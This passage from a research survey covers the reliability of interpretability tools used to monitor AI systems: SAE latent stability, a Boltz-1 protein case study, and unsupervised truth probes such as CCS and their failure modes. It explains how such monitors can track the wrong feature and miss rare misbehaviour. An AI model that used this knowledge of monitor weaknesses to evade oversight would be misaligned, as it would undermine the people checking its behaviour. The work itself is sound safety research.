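for some constant $C$. The most common features come first, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones without losing those already found. The theorem requires that no feature always occurs together with another, although a second version allows for parent and child features.

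The condition is hard to meet for rare features. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 inputs, and 1,000 other features outside the $m$ most common each occur in one of every 100,000. Then $T(m)$ is at least 0.01, a hundred times the frequency of the behaviour. The theorem gives no guarantee here unless $C$ is very small, although Peng and colleagues recovered many more features in simulations than the theorem guarantees.

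Song and colleagues saw the same pattern between seeds. Matched latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired most often. They warn that rewarding consistency may favour common patterns over rare but important ones. This could be a serious drawback when monitoring for rare misbehaviour, because the relevant latent may be among the least likely to reappear.

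### Training for stability

Developers can also make latents more stable by changing how they train the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several SAE designs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate cut-off for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK SAEs train one dictionary to work with several values of $k$. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE's reconstruction reproduces.

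| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The most stable designs reconstruct activations less accurately, but JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents. However, it uses slightly more active latents per token.

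Another option is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, with far fewer unstable latents, and did slightly better on two benchmarks and slightly worse on two others. During this training, some latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests those directions are useful for reconstruction.

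Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among latents that were still alive, the share with a strict match across seeds rose from less than 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty killed most of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive in one setting. If 35% of those had a match, the number of reproducible latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative increase than the rise in their share.

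They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model writes and checking whether the text moves towards the described concept. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalized one. But these rates cover only latents with a valid description. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of 300 from the penalized SAE. If we count latents without a description as failures, the penalized SAE's rate drops to 8.0%, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

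Training an SAE so that more of its latents reappear across runs can make reappearance weaker evidence that a latent is real, depending on how much more often artefacts reappear too. Suppose half of an SAE's latents are real features and half are artefacts. If 90% of the real features and 10% of the artefacts reappear, then 90% of the latents that reappear are real. A new training method might raise these rates to 99% and 66%. More latents would reappear, but only 60% of them would be real. If the method instead raised the rate for real features to 99% and left the rate for artefacts at 10%, reappearance would be slightly better evidence than before.

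In the extreme case, every run uses the same seed, so every latent reappears and the reappearance is uninformative. Another group unintentionally compared same-seed SAEs when it reported good matches between neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's developers that all its SAEs had started from the same seed. Selecting for stability causes a similar problem. If a developer keeps the latents that reappeared most often in ten runs, their high rate in those runs is a result of the selection, so only new runs can confirm it.

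Repeating training can't distinguish real features from artefacts that the training method makes reproducible. Artificial data can help because its true features are known, so ConSDL's near-perfect recovery of them is better evidence for the method than its consistency across runs. On a real model, the developer can repeat the random-weights control with the new training method. If many latents also reappear across runs on the random-weights model, the extra stability probably comes from the method rather than from anything the language model learned.

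## A stability filter that discarded validated protein features

Researchers already know what many parts of proteins do, so they can use that knowledge to check reappearing latents on a real model. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used a stability filter to choose which of a protein model's latents to show to a language model for judging. The stable latents passed the judge's test far more often than the others. But the filter also discarded five latents whose biological meaning the researchers could confirm, and the filter and the judge both tended to select the same simple kind of latent.

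### A model with partly known answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common types. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso et al., 2025) introduced Boltz-1, an open model that predicts these shapes about as accurately as AlphaFold3. Its first part, the trunk, processes the chain in 48 layers, and its second part generates the positions of the atoms. In the trunk, each amino acid in the chain, called a residue, has a vector of 384 numbers, so residues play the role that tokens play in a language model.

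The labels come from SwissProt, a curated database that records, for example, which residues of a protein bind zinc, but has many gaps. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked at residues that a detector had marked as part of a helix but SwissProt had not. According to more complete labels, 90% of these residues were in helices. So although a match with SwissProt is good evidence for a latent, the lack of a match is only weak evidence against it.

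SwissProt also describes proteins, not the features that Boltz-1 uses. Jedryszek and colleagues found a direction that detected strands, another common element of protein structure, with an F1 score of 0.78, but adding it to the activations didn't produce more strands. This failure matters less for a monitor, which only has to detect a property, than for someone who wants to change the model's behaviour.

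### The stability score and the intruder test

Jedryszek and Crook used three SAEs from that study, which differ only in seed. Each has 2,048 latents for layer 20 of the trunk and keeps the 256 largest activations for every residue. All three were trained with the weight penalty that Jedryszek and Crook had earlier tested on Pythia-70M, where it made latents reappear more often.

After merging near-duplicates within each SAE, the researchers paired the latents of the first SAE one-to-one with those of each of the other two. If $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the cosine similarities between a latent's decoder direction and those of its two partners, its stability is

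$$\text{stability} = \frac{|c_2| + |c_3|}{2}$$

The filter keeps latents that score at least 0.5. A latent with similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.55 and passes. This threshold is more lenient than the 0.7 used in most of the language-model studies, but still far above chance.

The judge's task was an intruder test, which Paulo and Belrose developed for latents of a small language model (*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, 2025). The judge sees four passages on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing gives 20% accuracy. The test doesn't require a description of the latent, so a poor description can't lower the latent's score. Across 56 latents, a language model's accuracy as judge correlated with the two researchers' own accuracy at 0.85.

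In the protein version, each passage is 33 residues long, and the residues on which the latent fires are highlighted. The intruder needs highlights too, and their positions could give it away. When the researchers placed them at random, a rule based only on the positions of the highlights found the intruder 80% of the time. They therefore copied the positions from another passage on which the latent fires, and the rule's accuracy fell to 20%.

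The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first seemed unable to do the task. It scored 17% even on the positive controls, 20 latents that clearly respond to a single amino acid. The cause was a 16-token limit on its answers, and it scored 97% when the limit was raised to 512. Without these controls, good latents would have looked meaningless.

### Four times as many passes

Jedryszek and Crook sampled 150 latents that fire fairly rarely and were able to test 141 of them. A latent passed if the judge found the intruder in at least half of its trials, of which there were usually about 40. By coincidence, 17 latents passed and 17 were stable, but only nine were both:

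| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Unstable | 8 | 116 | 124 |
| Total | 17 | 124 | 141 |

The pass rate was 53% for stable latents and 12% for the whole panel. Judging only the stable latents would reduce the evaluations needed per passing latent from 8.3 to 1.9, but would miss almost half of the latents that pass. The higher pass rate for stable latents fits earlier evidence from GPT-2, where Gerasimov and colleagues found that a language-model judge also gave stable latents higher scores.

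An association this strong is very unlikely to be chance in this panel, but its size is uncertain. Resampling the latents gave a range of 2.2 to 8.5 for the saving. The researchers also chose this frequency band after an earlier sampling method had shown no effect, so 4.4 is probably too high for latents in general. The filter saves money only at a large scale. Judging all 141 latents cost \$28.76, less than training two extra SAEs, while judging a full dictionary would cost about \$420 without the filter and \$43 with it.

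### Zinc and kinase latents below the cutoff

Passing the intruder test doesn't show what a latent detects. In a separate step, the language model wrote a description of each latent, and the researchers checked it against SwissProt and other biological labels. They decided which label each description implied before calculating whether that label fitted.

One latent, for example, fires on a histidine (a type of amino acid) in a short motif of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. About 53% of the residues on which it fires belong to this motif, compared with about 0.5% of all histidines in the data, so the motif is 114 times as common as expected. Comparing with all residues instead would have given a factor of 4,516, but much of that would be credit for simply firing on histidines. The table gives the same kind of figure for this latent and five others:

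| What the latent fires on | Enrichment | Passed the intruder test | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc-binding histidines and cysteines | 13.0 | Yes | No |
| Zinc-binding residues in cysteine-rich motifs | 10.8 | Yes | No |
| Cysteines in zinc-binding motifs | 8.9 | Yes | No |
| Zinc-binding residues (weakest of the four) | 6.2 | No | No |
| Histidine in the kinase motif | 114 | Yes | No |
| Lysines and arginines at binding or active sites | 20.3 | Yes | Yes |

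The four zinc latents and the kinase latent all fell below the cutoff, with stabilities between 0.21 and 0.41. The paper also reports that the filter kept only one of the five functional-site latents that passed the intruder test, the one for lysines and arginines. Those five exclude the weakest zinc latent, which had an accuracy of 0.42.

A lower cutoff wouldn't have solved the problem. The cutoff would have to be about 0.2 to keep all four zinc latents and the kinase latent, but below 0.25 the filter removes at most 28% of the panel and hardly improves the pass rate.

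The same pattern appears across all 17 latents that passed. Sixteen of their descriptions name a context that the researchers could check, such as zinc binding or the end of a helix. They confirmed the context for seven of the eight latents that the filter discarded, but for only four of the eight that it kept. These numbers are small, and two of the failures among the kept latents rest on very few residues, so the filter may not tend to keep latents with wrong descriptions. But it clearly didn't select for the ones with the best biological support.

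Unstable latents can still lie in the same subspace from run to run, as in the time-of-day example. To check for this, Jedryszek and Crook took up to eight latents in each SAE that fired most like the unstable one, and measured how much the subspaces they span overlap between seeds. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.02 for random ones. It averaged 0.13 for the zinc and kinase latents, compared with 0.36 for amino-acid latents and 0.23 for latents that had failed the intruder test. Another way of grouping latents might still reveal a shared subspace, since the researchers tried only one, but these results are not evidence that the other seeds had learned the same features in a different form.

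This is the study's most important result for anyone using stability to choose features. The sample is small, but a few well-supported latents are enough to show that a real association can fall below the cutoff, though not how often this happens.

### Amino-acid identity and the judge's verdicts

A very simple rule picked the intruder about as accurately as the judge did. The rule used only the amino-acid composition of the highlighted residues, while the judge also saw the rest of the passage, the protein's name and the annotations. Over 5,640 trials, the rule's accuracy was 0.363 and the judge's was 0.343. Sixteen of the 17 latents that passed with the judge also passed with the rule.

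This makes sense given how the test works. A typical trial for a zinc latent might highlight cysteines in four passages and a leucine in the fifth. The judge can find the leucine without knowing anything about zinc. The prompt also told the judge to consider amino-acid identity before anything more complex, which may have contributed to the bias. The researchers recommend intruders that match on amino acid, such as a cysteine that doesn't bind zinc. In a monitoring project, testing a latent that supposedly fires on false claims about test results would require honest claims about test results as intruders, because a judge could reject a recipe based on its topic alone.

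The researchers then tried a filter that needs even less compute. *Residue precision* is the share of the residues a latent fires on that are the most common amino acid among them. Calculating it takes only one SAE and no judge. They compared the two filters by average precision, which is calculated by going down each filter's ranking, taking the share of latents so far that pass each time another one passes, and averaging those shares. Residue precision scored 0.77 and stability 0.40, while a random order would score about 0.15.

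A residue precision cutoff of 0.5 selected 25 latents, including 14 of the 17 that passed. The top 17 latents by residue precision included 12 that passed, compared with nine of the top 17 by stability, a difference that could be due to chance.

This comparison doesn't show that residue precision finds better features. It tests how well a score predicts the judge's verdict, which depends mostly on amino-acid identity, so a score for amino-acid identity is bound to do well. Jedryszek and Crook also thought of this baseline only after seeing that it tracked the judge's accuracy on the same 141 latents, and they call the comparison exploratory. The annotations are a slightly more independent check. Residue precision kept four of the five functional-site latents that passed the intruder test, and lost the kinase latent only because that latent fires on fewer than 20 residues, too few for a score.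 All of these results come from one layer and one judge, and no human took the intruder test on these latents.

### How two criteria can share a bias

Stability and the intruder test could agree because both favour some third property, so their agreement isn't necessarily independent confirmation. This is possible even though they seem quite different, since stability compares decoder directions and the intruder test uses a language model's reading of examples.

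Suppose a dictionary has 100 latents, 20 of which are plain amino-acid detectors. Each of two criteria accepts 80% of the plain detectors and 10% of the others, and their results are independent within each group. Each criterion then accepts 24 latents. We expect both to accept $20 \times 0.8^2 + 80 \times 0.1^2 = 13.6$ latents, so a latent that passes the first has a 57% chance of passing the second, compared with 24% for latents in general. Using both criteria also makes the selection less varied. Plain detectors are 20% of the dictionary, 67% of the latents that pass one criterion, and 94% of those that pass both. If the useful latents are among the other 80, the second criterion removes most of those the first kept.

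Comparing latents of the same type can show whether a correlation comes from differences between types. In an analysis without the judge, Jedryszek and Crook took the best latent for each of 35 known concepts in each of 21 layers. The correlation between stability and F1 score was 0.51 across all these latents, but only 0.09 to 0.19 within a single type of concept. Amino-acid latents were high on both measures, which raised the overall correlation.

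At layer 20, the first SAE had several latents for each of 18 amino acids that fired mostly on that amino acid. The latent that covered the largest share of the amino acid's occurrences was stable in all 18 cases, but only 29 of the other 78 latents were. Each training run seems to find one general detector for each amino acid, while the more specialised ones vary between runs. General detectors also do better on the intruder test, but by less, because specialised latents can pass if they fire on only one amino acid. This explains how the zinc latents could pass the judge's test and still fail the filter.

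Stability does seem to carry some information beyond this. The researchers tested 4,881 latents that fire fairly rarely against a list of 15 concepts that excludes amino-acid identity. Keeping only the stable latents nearly doubled the share that matched a concept. But some of these concepts occur on only one amino acid, as disulfide bonds do on cysteine, so general amino-acid detectors may account for part of the improvement.

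A null control from another protein model suggests that general detectors are poor evidence of learned biology. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on a version of ESM-2 with shuffled weights and still found hundreds of latents strongly associated with single amino acids, but none for biological concepts. The amino acids are part of the input, so even a network with shuffled weights passes on information about them. Nobody has reported the same control for Boltz-1, but six of the 17 latents that passed the intruder test would meet *InterPLM*'s criterion for an amino-acid latent. The stability filter kept most of the general detectors.

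Adding more judges may not help because, as with repeated clustering, it only reduces the errors that differ between them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language-model judges' ratings of other models' behaviour agreed with those models' self-reports, while human ratings of the same samples did not. On the Boltz-1 controls, two other Claude models scored at least 96%, about the same as the original judge. But all 20 controls were amino-acid latents, so this agreement doesn't show whether any of the three would recognise a zinc-binding site.

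## Consistency and majority agreement in the search for truthful answers

Agreement can also help identify which statements a language model treats as true. A detector for this would be useful in monitoring, because an operator could compare its verdicts with what the model writes and investigate the differences. Labeling statements to build or test such a detector is difficult, since people may not know the right answer or whether the model knows it. Researchers have tried two substitutes for labels. One is to require that a detector give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation (consistency). The other is to accept the verdict that most detectors give (majority agreement).

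### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$), exactly one of which is true.

The language model reads both statements, and CCS takes the activation at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between the two activations is the final word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. The probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and converts it to a number $p(x)$ between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the statement is true. The loss for each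 pair uses no labels:

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term favors confident outputs. Outputting 0.5 twice gives a loss of 0.25, while outputting 0.95 and 0.05 gives a loss of 0.0025. After training, the probe's answer to a question is "yes" if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ is above 0.5.

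Burns and colleagues hoped that few features besides truth would be consistent under negation. This seems plausible at first. For example, a statement and its negation are in the same language, so a probe that detects Arabic has a high loss.

In the first tests, across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It also withstood misleading prompts. When the prompt began with wrong answers to other questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly, but its accuracy with CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

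However, the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because swapping the ends hardly changes the loss. Burns and colleagues described a way to settle this without labels in principle, but in their tests they reported the better of the two options, which requires labels to identify. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, includes CCS and also uses labels for this step.

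### Any yes/no classification reaches zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth at all. Let $f$ be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = f(x), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - f(x)$$

The first term of the loss is then $[f(x) - (1 - (1 - f(x)))]^2 = 0$. The second term is also zero, because one of $f(x)$ and $1 - f(x)$ is always 0. The probe's answer to each question is the average of $f(x)$ and $f(x)$, which is $f(x)$. A set of 1,000 questions has $2^{1000}$ possible classifications, and for each one there is a probe with zero loss.

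A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so one might hope that truth still has the lowest loss among realistic probes. The second theorem rules this out as a general argument. Take any trained probe and any classification $g$. Wherever the probe's answer differs from $g$, replace both of its outputs by 1 minus their value. The first term of the loss is the square of $p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1$, and the replacement only changes the sign inside the square. For the second term, Farquhar and colleagues used a corrected version that treats outputs near 1 the same as outputs near 0:

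$$\min\big(p(x^+),\; p(x^-),\; 1-p(x^+),\; 1-p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The replacement leaves this unchanged too, so the new probe has exactly the same loss as the old one but gives the answers in $g$. As with the rotated factors of the image models, the objective does not distinguish the right solution from the wrong ones.

Both theorems allow the probe to be any function, but CCS normally uses a weighted sum, which can't represent most classifications. So the theorems show only that a low loss isn't evidence that CCS has learned truth, not that it will learn something else.

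### Inserted words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS learns in practice, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022. They compared CCS with two methods that ignore consistency. Both use the difference between the two activations in each pair. One takes the leading PCA direction of these differences, and the other splits them into two groups with k-means. The researchers ran every method with 50 random seeds.

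The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and all the methods did well on ordinary prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means now mostly detected which word was present, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

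This result is puzzling, because both statements in a pair end in the same word. A probe that reads only that word gives them equal outputs, and its loss can't go below 0.2. To get a low loss, it has to read a combination of features, such as whether exactly one of "the answer is positive" and "the last word is Banana" holds. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that such combinations can mislead a probe even when the original feature is the same in both statements. Removing them all would be hard, because truth is also a combination here. A statement is true if the answer it gives matches the review.

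In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was more resistant, and the researchers used five statements of Alice's view to get a clear effect.

Another version of the experiment did not include an opinion on each text. The task was to identify a text's topic, and the examples in the prompt showed that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random seed, gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means still mostly gave the right answer.

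Probes trained with labels still worked well throughout these experiments, so the correct answers were still present in the activations. It's less certain that the probes trained without labels had found Alice's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could get the same results in the film-review test by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end. In a later discussion, they also describe a failed attempt to get CCS to find the mistaken beliefs of people with a particular political stance. This mostly produced inaccurate probes that differed between runs.

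The problem can occur even when a prompt has no strange words or opinionated characters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with a plain prompt and better when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret each question literally. Both prompts are reasonable, and someone without labels wouldn't know which one worked better.

### What the probe prefers

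One reply to the theorems is that what a method finds depends on its built-in biases as well as its loss. The way a VAE adds noise makes its loss favour some encodings over others, which can make agreement between runs informative. CCS might likewise favour truth because of the type of probe, the optimizer or the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues accept this possibility but note that the case for CCS then rests on experiments rather than on the logic of negation.

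Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, identified one of these preferences. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with the full loss and with each of its two terms alone. The table gives the average accuracy over 30 seeds, in percent, on five datasets where CCS works well:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
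| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The consistency term was the reason to expect CCS to find truth, but it has little effect on the result, which depends mostly on the confidence term. Schouten and Bloem explain that a probe can only be confident if the activations vary a lot along its direction, so the confidence term pulls it towards the directions of greatest variation. In well-made pairs, truth is often the main thing that varies. This also explains why PCA, which ignores consistency, did almost as well as CCS in the original experiments, scoring 70.1% compared with 71.2%.

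If something else varies more than truth, the same preference leads to the wrong feature. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, CCS averaged 59% and never exceeded 68%. Schouten and Bloem replaced the search with a calculation that ranks directions by how strongly the two statements in a pair contrast along them. For Amazon reviews, the contrast was clearly stronger along one direction than along the rest, but for COPA two directions stood out. The first seemed to track whether an answer described something pleasant, such as guests being gracious instead of going hungry. The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

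This list is useful without labels because several large values suggest that the pairs differ in more than one way. Schouten and Bloem still needed examples to interpret the first direction and labels to check the second. A single large value doesn't prove that the pairs differ in truth, since an inserted word could also produce one.

EleutherAI, a research group, proposed also requiring a truth detector to give the same verdict on different phrasings of a statement. This would probably exclude some accidental features, such as those that depend on exact wording. But a feature that tracks Alice's opinion of a review could still pass, because her opinion doesn't change when someone rephrases the review. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist, because a capable model can represent what many different people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as its own.

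Consistency tests also benefit from a null control. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to pairs of harmful and harmless statements, some of which differed only in the word "not". In the control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse for models that had appeared to separate harmful from harmless statements, as they should if the probe depends on the negation. Scores didn't get worse for other models.

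### Stress tests on newer models

The inserted words were artificial, so the results may not apply to ordinary data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions. They used the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, before any training to act as an assistant.

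Some of the methods were probes, including CCS, PCA, probes pointing in random directions, and a probe trained with labels on a much easier task. Others used only prompts. In the simplest of these, the model judged a claim without any examples. In *bootstrapped* prompting, the model labeled some examples, then labeled them again with its earlier labels included in the prompt, and repeated this several times. This is also a form of agreement, since each new label tends to fit the earlier ones. For comparison, the researchers also used the correct labels to train probes and write prompts.

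The researchers gave the unsupervised probes some help that a real user wouldn't have. They used labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true", and they chose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems. Because this help could have improved the results, the probes' failures are more convincing than their successes.

The first test used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The model saw two solutions, one of them correct, and had to judge which was better. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt in which a professor gave the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and writing one solution in a different tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues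 suspect that the professor's opinion is a more prominent feature in the model.

The next two tests used features that were already in the data. LIAR contains statements by politicians, labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was correct, nearly all the methods' answers still matched the political labels better. The only exceptions were ensembles of PCA directions, which combine the scores of many probes.

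Civil Comments contains online comments labeled for several kinds of incivility. The researchers asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. For every method except bootstrapped prompting, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, they matched the explicitness labels. A monitor built this way could detect something other than the property specified in its prompt.

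Despite these failures, many methods without labels do well on unmodified maths problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a related method that searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. According to Canavan and colleagues, training on these labels can match training on correct ones when the dataset is small. But the 2025 paper also includes a task designed to defeat the method, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

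Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods with training data in which one class was rare or missing, and most performed poorly in at least some of these cases.

### Confident answers without a right answer

A good detector should also give an intermediate score when a question has no factual answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths solutions with political claims about what people or governments ought to do. They wanted correct solutions to score high, incorrect ones low and the political claims in between.

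Their measure of relative confidence compares how widely the two sets of scores are spread. If $G$ is the set of maths scores and $P$ the set of political scores, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, it is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

Suppose half of the maths scores are 1 and half are −1. If every political claim scores 0, the measure is 100%. If the political scores are also split between 1 and −1, it is 50%.

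All the methods that used no correct labels for the task scored below 60%, including some that ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. If the political and maths scores have the same mean, a value below 60% means the political scores were spread more than 80% as widely, so the methods assigned about as much confidence to political opinions as to arithmetic.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS largely learned to tell maths from politics, which is also a consistent yes/no classification. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its labels were highly consistent with each other, but only because they all followed the same political line.

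Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of school maths and political opinion is unrealistic, and that the contrast between the two made them easy to separate by source. The overconfidence could still matter for a monitor, because an operator would want the detector to flag ambiguous transcripts for a person to look at.

### When a majority vote helps

Canavan and colleagues also hoped that combining many detectors would help, because at least some of them might track the truth. Whether combining them helps depends on how their errors are related.

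Take five detectors that are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.837$$

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%. With 25 such detectors it would be about 98%.

Now suppose that all five detectors rely on the same spurious cue, such as a confident tone, and that this cue matches the truth 70% of the time. They always give the same answer, so the majority is right 70% of the time, however many detectors vote. If only three of the five rely on the cue, the majority answer still follows it, even if the other two detectors are always right.

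A unanimous vote is also hard to interpret. The five independent detectors would all agree in only about 17% of cases, and when they did, they would be right 98.6% of the time. The five that share a cue always agree but are right only 70% of the time. Five perfect detectors would always agree too, so the rate of agreement can't be used to tell perfect detectors from ones that share a flaw.

Methods that look very different can share errors. Two independent methods that are each right 70% of the time should give the same answer in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of cases. Farquhar and colleagues calculated this expected rate for CCS and PCA, using the accuracy each had in practice, and found that the two always agreed more often. Someone who used one to confirm the other would overestimate the evidence.

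### Consensus weighting

Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading PCA directions. A probe can be backwards, giving high scores to false claims, and would then cancel out the others if simply added to them. To prevent this, *consensus weighting* adds the probes one at a time. Each new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current total on more than half of the training examples, and otherwise a weight of −1, which reverses its answers.

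Suppose that, in a simplified version of the professor test, activations differ in only two ways. They differ by one unit along one direction, depending on which solution is correct, and by three units along a perpendicular direction, depending on which solution the professor prefers. A probe with a random direction labels each example by whichever feature contributes more to its score. For about 80% of directions, that feature is the professor's preference.

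Once the total follows the professor, any other probe that follows the professor agrees with the total on all the examples or on none, and in both cases its weight makes it strengthen the total. A probe that follows correctness agrees with the total on about half of the examples, so its weight is more or less arbitrary, and these probes partly cancel each other out. A single random probe has a 20% chance of following correctness, but the combined detector will usually follow the professor. If the first few probes happen to follow correctness, the total can end up following correctness too, though this is less likely.

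Combining probes helped in some tests but not others. PCA ensembles avoided the political feature on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. They may have succeeded on LIAR because PCA directions are perpendicular, so if one captures political leaning, the others are less likely to repeat it, whereas many random probes can share the same dominant feature. Rescaling all the probes so that none would dominate because of its larger scores made the results worse when the professor's opinion was present.

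### What a few easy labels added

The remaining option was to use a small amount of supervision from an easier task. Canavan and colleagues took labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and tried training a probe on them alone, adding them to the CCS loss, and using them to weight the probes in an ensemble. The last method gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy task, so a probe with an area under the curve of 0.9 on that task gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5.

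This seems like a reasonable way to exclude many wrong features, since a probe that only detects political leaning should be useless for comparing numbers. The combinations did better than other methods in some tests, but none was reliable across all of them. On LIAR, even the probe trained on the easy labels matched political leaning better than factual correctness. The number comparisons contain no politics, so training on them couldn't make the probe ignore it. Easy labels also didn't fix the overconfidence on political claims.

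Even a few labels from the task itself would be much more informative. In the professor test, a probe that only follows the professor's opinion is right half the time, because the researchers chose that opinion at random. It would get at least 15 of 20 random labelled examples right about 2% of the time, while a probe with 90% accuracy would do so about 99% of the time. Twenty labels would therefore usually be enough to tell these two probes apart, but not to choose the best of thousands.

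For some uses, even 20 reliable labels may be too hard to get. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. They warn that a detector that tracks the wrong feature could then go unnoticed until it fails badly.

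## Explanation scores that random features also pass

The automatic interpretability score is another form of agreement, between a language model that describes a latent and one that uses the description to predict where the latent fires. SAEs with random parts can get almost the same score as fully trained ones.

### How the score works

Korznikov and colleagues used a typical version of the score. They picked 200 live latents at random from each SAE and scored each one in four steps:

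1. Collect up to 15 text sequences on which the latent fires most strongly.
2. Show them to a language model (GPT-4o-mini), which writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
3. Collect 100 test sequences, 50 on which the latent fires and 50 random ones on which it doesn't.
4. Give the description to a separate GPT-4o-mini, which predicts for each test sequence whether the latent fires.

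This test is called *detection*, and its score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. In *fuzzing*, the judge sees a sequence with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent fires on those tokens. In *simulation*, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.

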